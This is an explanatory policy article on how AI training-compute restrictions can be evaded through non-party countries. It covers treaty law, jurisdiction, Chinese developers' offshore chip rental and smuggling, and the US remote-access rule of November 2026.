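# AI training restrictions and the countries outside them

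## Whom a training restriction binds

A training restriction is a law or treaty that forbids certain ways of building an AI model or attaches duties to them. Some apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation. Others limit who can buy the chips used for it. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which governments would ban the largest projects outright. All of these rules are difficult to apply in practice because a developer can do the computing in any country that has the chips and the electricity, then send the result home as a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that are harder to manage without strong international coordination.

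Whether a rule can follow a firm that relocates depends partly on what the firm needs for the work and partly on international law.

### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters from data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. A lawmaker can set a limit in either unit.

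Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If the chips sustain a third of that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 9,500 chip-years, or just under four months on 30,000 H100s.

A training threshold is the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which a law or treaty forbids a training run or imposes requirements on it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Executive Order 14110, the United States required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such rules, lists the EU threshold as in force and the US order as revoked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et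 al., 2025) proposes prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues defend FLOP as a trigger because a regulator can count it before anyone knows what the model can do, though they also call it an indirect proxy for risk. A fixed threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. First, developers keep building bigger models, so the threshold covers more developers each year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, reports in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons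 at length or samples many answers. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up has to police training runs that fit into smaller buildings in more countries.

For now, large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of this packaging capacity and memory supply in 2025. The few governments with authority over these firms can restrict training abroad by restricting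 the chips, while other governments have to reach the developer some other way.

### Why a treaty stops at its parties

No treaty caps AI training today. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the convention's risk provisions cover AI systems in general and create no duty specific to general-purpose models.

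If states agreed on a cap, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) would determine whom it bound. Article 2 defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State", or non-party. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent.

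The next articles set different consent rules for obligations and rights. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, revoking an accepted obligation requires the consent of both the parties and the non-party, unless they agreed otherwise, and the parties cannot withdraw a right that they meant to be irrevocable. The parties to a training cap could therefore offer outsiders a benefit, such as access to approved models, without first getting their written acceptance, but they could extend the cap itself only to outsiders that expressly accepted it in writing.

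A state that has signed a treaty may still be a non-party, because many treaties also require ratification, a separate act by which the state confirms its consent, which can come years later. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory would have trouble reconciling this duty with advertising itself as a haven for training runs above the cap, but could more easily defend letting its existing data centers carry on as before.

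A treaty rule can also bind a state that has refused to join if the rule becomes custom, the law that grows out of general state practice which states accept as obligatory. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows for this. It matters for the Convention itself, which has 119 parties, while roughly 70 states remain outside it. Custom generally needs wide and consistent practice, and states have no practice of capping training runs.

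The UN Security Council is faster. Under the UN Charter, member states must carry out its decisions whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. The encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007) gives the example of terrorism, where the Council required states to step up law enforcement and monitored what they did. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues identify as the centers of most frontier AI development.

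A treaty binds states, which must then regulate their companies. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty covers each party's entire territory unless a different intention appears. A party that prevents large training runs on its own territory may therefore have met its obligations even if its companies train abroad, unless the treaty also requires it to regulate them there.

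### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

A state that wants to regulate what its companies do abroad needs a recognised link to those activities. Oxman sets out the accepted grounds for jurisdiction, as does a 2006 survey by the secretariat of the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works on codifying international law.

| Ground | Link between the state and the conduct | Typical use |
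|---|---|---|
| Territory | At least part of the conduct happens in the state | A fraud that someone starts in one country and completes in another |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect inside the state | Foreign firms' anti-competitive agreements that affect the home market |
| Nationality | The person or company is the state's own | Taxing citizens who live abroad |
| Protection | Conduct abroad threatens the state's security or basic functions | Counterfeiting of its currency by foreigners |
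| Universality | None; certain international crimes are open to prosecution by any state | Piracy, genocide, torture |

Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim is their national. This has little bearing on training, because there is no victim at the time of the run.

Territory and nationality are the firm grounds for jurisdiction, and they often overlap, because a company working abroad is on one state's territory and registered in another. The effects ground traces back to a collision in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and Turkish sailors died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer when the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that it could. That harm was physical and had already happened, whereas a government that invoked effects against a foreign training run would usually be pointing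 to harm that might happen. Oxman reports that the effects ground is controversial even when the effects are real but only economic.

The protective principle looks like the better fit for a government that regards a very large training run as a security threat, but applying it would still be a considerable stretch, because its standard cases involve forged documents and attacks on diplomats. Universal jurisdiction is further off, since states would first have to make unauthorised training an international crime, as they did with torture.

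Lawyers separate the power to prescribe a rule from the power to enforce it, and borders limit enforcement far more strictly. In *Lotus*, the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Police, inspectors and customs officers need the host state's consent to act abroad. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 without that consent, the usual legal view is that they violated Argentina's sovereignty, however strong the case for trying him.

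Within its own territory, a state can fine the company, seize its local assets, or arrest its managers when they enter the country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a claim of jurisdiction over a data center does not amount to control of it. Control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

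### Five ways around a restriction

A developer can use an outside country in five ways. It can move its hardware there, rent hardware there, set up a subsidiary there, move its staff there, or train there and bring back the finished model. A company would probably combine them, but the legal grounds are easier to see one at a time.

Larch, an invented developer, is registered and headquartered in Arden, an invented state that has joined a treaty and forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Its neighbour Belmar has not joined and has no such law. Larch wants to do the run of 10^26 FLOP worked out above, with 30,000 H100s. By the conversion that Koopmanschap and Barten use, a site of that size draws around 30 megawatts, and they report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. Arden would have a fair chance of finding the building, but its problem is what it is allowed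 to do next.

Suppose Larch already owns the chips and ships them to Belmar. While the chips are in Arden, Arden has jurisdiction based on territory, so it can require an export permit and its customs officers can stop the shipment. After delivery, its only remaining basis for jurisdiction is the nationality of the owner, Larch. If Larch instead orders new chips for delivery straight to Belmar, they never pass through Arden's customs. Only the states where the chips' designers and manufacturers operate can control that sale.

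When Larch rents computing power from a data center in Belmar, its engineers send code and data over the network, so Arden has no shipment of hardware to stop. Chinese developers have trained models abroad in much the same way under US chip controls. Arden can still claim jurisdiction based on nationality, since Larch is the customer. It can also claim territorial jurisdiction if the engineers launch the run from Arden. Oxman explains that a state may assert territorial jurisdiction over an offence that began on its territory, as well as one carried out there.

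Arden may have another means of control if the data center's operator is also an Arden company. This is a realistic possibility for the United States. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data center projects outside the country and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. These figures are rough because the data include planned projects, stop in 2024, and don't identify the operator of about half the projects. A smaller state would have far fewer operators abroad, and Larch could choose a Belmar firm anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats commitments from every state that hosts large-scale computing as a requirement for a workable agreement, since a host outside the agreement could rent its machines to a state bound by it.

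A company can try to avoid jurisdiction based on nationality by setting up a foreign subsidiary. Suppose Larch registers a new company, Larch Belmar, which buys the chips and does the training. States disagree about which companies count as theirs. Many look to the place of registration, others to the company's seat, and some, for certain purposes, to whoever controls it. If control is the test, Arden could regulate Larch Belmar as its own. The United States has tried this by applying export restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. European and Latin American governments protested, and some states passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with a foreign state's enforcement. Belmar could do the same. Arden has a stronger legal basis if it regulates the parent, forbidding Larch to fund, staff or direct a run that would be illegal in Arden. Nationality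 and territory both support that rule, and Arden can reach the assets it would seize to enforce it.

Larch's researchers might instead resign, move to Belmar and join an unrelated company. Arden would then have no parent company to regulate. It could still use the nationality ground to punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, if its legislature has passed a law that allows this. Many legislatures have passed such laws sparingly. According to the Commission's survey, common law countries tend to reserve them for very serious crimes, such as treason, murder and bigamy. Arden cannot reach the foreign researchers on Larch's team once they leave, and in practice it cannot reach citizens who never come back.

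The finished model is small enough to send home over the network. If Larch offers it to customers in Arden, Arden's jurisdiction again rests on territory, because the sale happens there, whatever Belmar's law allowed during training. EU lawmakers anticipated a similar case in a recital of the AI Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). They extend the regulation to providers in third countries whose systems' output is intended for use in the Union, and give preventing circumvention as a reason.

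Once a training run has taken place, Arden's strongest power is control over its own market, but that works only on a developer that wants Arden's customers. Larch could sell elsewhere, or it could publish the model's parameters, leaving Arden to pursue individual users. And if Arden set its threshold to prevent such a model from existing at all, a ban on selling it comes too late.

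## How Chinese developers trained models abroad under US chip controls

Chinese companies are the best-documented case of developers moving training runs to countries outside the restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. Several Chinese developers have since trained models on American chips in Malaysia and Singapore, which US law largely allowed.

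The case is only a partial guide to how a cap on training would work. The US rules are export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users. They restrict who can obtain chips but do not limit the size of a training run, so a Chinese developer with lawful access to enough chips abroad could train a model of any size. China had also not agreed to the US restrictions, so no government was using nationality jurisdiction, the power to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, to stop the runs. If China joined a treaty capping training, it could use that power against its own developers.

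### The rules from October 2022 to August 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. It regulates American goods anywhere in the world, along with many foreign products that depend on American technology, so it can require a licence when a factory in Taiwan ships Nvidia chips to a data center in Malaysia.

Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, until October 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The first controls, introduced that month, applied to shipments to China. Because the license requirement depended on the destination, a Chinese company could still buy chips for a data center it owned in another country.

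BIS closed that gap on 17 November 2023, when it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. The same requirement covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives this history.

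The new requirement still depended on who bought the chips. A Singaporean or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy them for a data center in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. Under this arrangement, called remote access, customers use chips in another country over a network. They never receive a chip, so BIS had no export to them to license. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* quotes a Singapore data center executive who called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

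In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for the most powerful chips and capped purchases country by country. In a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, Thea Kendler, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, said foreign buyers would have had to accept national-security conditions, which could have included a bar on Chinese companies using the chips. Jacobs goes further, saying the rule would have made leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers a violation. In Kendler's account, that would have depended on the terms officials set for each buyer.

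The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main restrictions took effect. BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements and warned American companies to take steps against customers using their chips to train Chinese models. The warning did not create a general licence requirement for renting chips. American suppliers could not easily act on it, because several intermediaries usually stood between them and the Chinese user.

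BIS had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but had left the rule in its regulations. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. BIS promised a replacement rule but had not issued one by early June 2026. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. The office cannot make BIS enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the decision probably changed little in practice.

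The partly abandoned rule had moved the November 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as the worldwide requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing. Exporters therefore asked whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that they did. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers, wherever those customers operate.

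This guidance confirmed an old requirement and added no limits on renting. It also let "bona fide" operators of existing data centers keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, if they otherwise followed the regulations. BIS did not define "bona fide".

The administration partly reopened direct sales to China in January 2026, when BIS began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100, and comparable chips. The rule limits these exports to half of the volume sold in the United States, which IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates at about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that officials will struggle to audit compliance with the conditions once the chips are in China, and adds that Beijing can choose which imports to approve. In November 2026,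 the Indian newspaper Business Standard still described Nvidia as shut out of the Chinese market, so Chinese developers who wanted its best chips still had reason to look abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring some remote use of American chips under export control law, was still before Congress in July 2026. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described the cloud as a largely unregulated way for China to get computing power without possessing the chips. In November 2026 BIS first required licences for supplying foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

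### Renting servers in Southeast Asia

The *Wall Street Journal* report describes an unnamed Chinese developer's training project in Malaysia. In early March 2025, four of the developer's engineers flew there from Beijing with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, knowing that major changes would be hard to make abroad. They brought back several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

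Nvidia's standard AI servers hold eight chips each, so 300 of them would contain about 2,400. If the chips were H100s running at a third of peak speed, they would take almost five months to complete 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and about two weeks to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A cluster this size would draw around 2.4 megawatts, and satellites reliably detect data centers only above 10 megawatts. Even if the whole building were large enough to spot, a satellite image would not show who the tenant was.

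The developer had used the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing chip users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The companies hoped that a local name would attract less scrutiny. The November 2023 licence requirement would have applied if the new company had bought the chips, because its ultimate owner was Chinese, but it did not apply to renting them. The *Journal* could not establish whether anyone in the chain had broken US rules.

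Larger companies also trained abroad. Jacobs summarises a 2025 *Financial Times* report in which anonymous sources said that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. The sources described a steady shift to training abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Both companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, who kept legal control of the hardware. Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips to run their trained models for customers. DeepSeek was the exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the latest bans and could still train inside China.

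Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and concluded in November 2026 that the companies had developed them on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The United States bars the export of Blackwell chips to China. If he is right, DeepSeek's stockpile cannot fully explain its recent models. His analysis does not show whether the companies rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China.

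The rented sites grew quickly in 2026. Those with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which draws on Epoch AI's tracking of data centers. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Operators seldom name their customers, so the tenants' identities are partly guesswork. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which it identifies only as an international tech firm with a major short-video service. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance.

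ByteDance and Alibaba needed US licences to put H200s in their own data centers abroad, but not to use chips in someone else's. They had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and in November 2026 BIS returned every application without action, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives. Oracle, an American company, had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but it cancelled the lease early in the same month after US officials raised concerns. A government can put this kind of pressure on its own country's companies without a rule against renting, but it has much less influence over a Malaysian or Singaporean operator.

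### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor stay there, but smugglers take chips into China without a licence, which breaks US law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

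Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth only about $13.4 million in total.

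Host governments have more reason to act against chip smuggling than against chip rental. Singapore has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, but will not condone companies using their association with Singapore to avoid them. In February 2025, its authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers. Malaysia can also require permits under its Strategic Trade Act for chips that leave the country. But Chinese customers can use chips in a Malaysian data center without the chips leaving Malaysia.

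Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the subject of the largest public dispute over which side of this line a business is on. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) reports that the company openly buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers across Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power, including to Alibaba. The United States tolerated that business. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

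Many of Megaspeed's chips allegedly ended up in China. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a *Financial Times* investigation which found, from trade data, that the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware from a US-based server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. The claim that traders moved many of the processors through several countries into China comes from unnamed sources. Singapore's *Straits Times* reported that Indonesian police had raided another Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks with the chips missing. Empty racks are consistent with smuggling but do not establish where the chips went.

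US officials opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 and visited it in June 2025. The Justice and Commerce departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in 2025, but the *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. The case became widely known in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left his post over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

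C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners of Megaspeed who may have ties to China. If the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, exporters have needed a licence to ship it advanced chips since November 2023, even if the chips never left Malaysia. US authorities have been examining Megaspeed's ownership as well as the smuggling claims. Enforcing the headquarters rule requires knowing who owns a buyer, and policing smuggling requires knowing where the chips are, but neither identifies the customers who use the chips remotely.

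### How much computing power China gets from abroad

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' Russian-language summary, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, gives the estimates as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 (about 22%) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million for 2027 (about 32%).

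The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power available through foreign cloud platforms. The last two are especially hard to count, because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies rarely publish customer lists. An analyst who assumes that chips delivered to Malaysia stay there will also count some smuggled chips as rented ones. The 2027 share is a forecast, and the US rule of November 2026 could make it wrong.

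In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's computing power. By November, with a new model, it had lowered the estimate to about a fifth and advised readers to treat its numbers as "illustrative, not gospel". King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, allows for a much larger role, calculating that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by over 60%.

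These totals include computing power that companies use to run finished models as well as to train new ones. Rented chips probably matter more for training than their overall share suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. When ChinaTalk counted only the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough to run 40 copies of the previous section's 30,000-chip example at once. The exact share is uncertain, but by late 2026 offshore renting was clearly a major source of training capacity for Chinese developers.

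### Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics argue that the controls will defeat themselves. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says that export restrictions can work for a while but give buyers a strong incentive to find other suppliers, who then tend to stay in business. It cites a Chinese model from June 2026 that its developer reportedly trained on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and aims to release it in 2027. Huawei has said that a later training chip will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule.

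Estimates put Chinese production of AI chips far below American production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, to 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power Huawei produces would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is making better chips and more of them. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

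These figures are evidence against the claim that China has nearly caught up, but not against the claim that the controls made Chinese companies try harder. That depends on what China would have done without them, and its government had set targets for domestic chip production in the Made in China 2025 plan, years before the first AI chip controls. Chip controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips Huawei can make. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the stalled progress of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the equipment controls. Offshore renting also weakened the incentive to buy from Huawei, since a developer who could use Nvidia chips in Johor had less need to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Many large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for training.

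Huawei's small market share would be less reassuring to a government trying to enforce a cap, because a single run above the threshold breaches it, while export controls can succeed by keeping a rival's total computing power far behind. Feith's figures put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, each more powerful than an H100, and the 10^26 FLOP run in the previous section needed only 30,000 H100s. Huawei's chips are harder to use for training, and Chinese companies want them for other work too. But even at 1% or 2% of American output, a year's production would be enough for a run of that size.

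## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

On 19 November 2026, BIS put into force a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it at once, although BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

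The rule restricts renting without banning it outright. Companies that supply the chips now need a licence for some sales, and some data centers that already have the chips need one too. The United States can therefore apply the rule when a Malaysian company rents computing power to a Chinese one, although neither is American. In the rule, "super intelligence" means AI in general and is unrelated to the proposed bans on superintelligence.

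### How section 744.24 works

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the US export regulations, requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they are going to a data center that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are the companies that the November 2023 requirement already covered, with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

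The covered goods are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the minimum for the main category of chip as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with enough computing power per unit of area. The H100, at 15,824, is well above both. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

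The new section applies to data centers in any foreign country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the section does not by its terms cover renting chips in American data centers, because those chips have not left the country. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor could still try to rent some in Virginia.

"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the rule makes it hard for a seller to avoid knowing. Under a note to the section, BIS expects the seller to collect information about how the data center checks its customers, and to be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, that is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller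 resolves it before going ahead.

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have bought in a year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. If the roughly 300 servers that an unnamed developer rented in Malaysia in 2025 held H100s, the developer would have used roughly 38 million TPP, about three times the new limit.

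BIS counts computing power at one data center or across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that facilities are linked if physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between two networked buildings.

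The law firm also warns that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has 7.9 million TPP, under the limit, but together they have 79 million. The section refers to access "to or for companies", in the plural, which favours adding them up. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to raise this question in their comments to BIS.

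The section covers rentals made through a middleman. A data center that rents to a Singaporean reseller is still providing computing power "for" a Chinese company if the reseller passes that power on to the company. Sellers and operators may therefore need to know who their customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some will have to renegotiate contracts that give them no right to ask.

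The section also applies to chips that have already reached their destination. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Although the chips have not moved, BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)". The operator needs a licence for it, even if it had no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who needs no licence for a sale must still warn the buyer about this duty.

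Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue after that without one, even if they have applied, "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that companies could reasonably expect it to include anything above 12 million TPP. As recently as May 2026, BIS had told bona fide operators that they could carry on until further notice.

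BIS will decide applications case by case, and none of its usual licensing exceptions apply. The rule's one exclusion covers computing power that the data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out any system that generates new content. A supplier to ByteDance, the probable tenant of the largest Johor sites, could therefore claim the exclusion for computing power that only ranks TikTok videos, but not for training a language model. The same chips can do both, so BIS would depend heavily on what the parties told it.

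### Which customers and models count

Law firms describe the covered customers differently. Jones Day includes companies owned or controlled by people or entities in the restricted countries, while most of the others mention only companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, there. The wording of section 744.24 that National Law Review quotes supports the narrower description. The note on customer checks includes ownership and control, so a seller has to ask about them, but they do not by themselves make a customer a restricted company.

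The licence requirement may not apply to a company that Chinese investors control without a Chinese parent company. Suppose three Chinese citizens own a Singaporean firm through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The firm's headquarters and its ultimate corporate parent are both outside China. The seller's checks would still reveal the owners, and the seller would have to consider whether the firm was buying computing power for someone in China. BIS says in the rule's explanatory preamble that these checks should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". BIS can also write to a supplier to require a licence for a particular customer, though a broader definition would have closed the gap more simply.

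The firms also differ over models that an unrestricted company trains for a restricted one. A&O Shearman and Jones Day present this as part of the licence requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer traces it to the preamble, where BIS interprets the requirement to include a data center whose customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. The section itself contains the general phrase "to or for companies", and the preamble gives BIS's interpretation of "for". This interpretation shows how BIS intends to enforce the section, but a company could argue in court that it goes beyond the text.

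The argument would be strongest where a developer only provides a model. On BIS's reading, if a Singaporean developer rents a large cluster in Malaysia for its own purposes and then sells a bank in Shanghai access to its model, the data center could come under the licence requirement. Training a model to order for the bank is much closer to the ordinary meaning of providing computing power "for" it. Under either reading, the developer could still train models of any size for customers elsewhere.

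### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the unauthorised movement of chips to places such as China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

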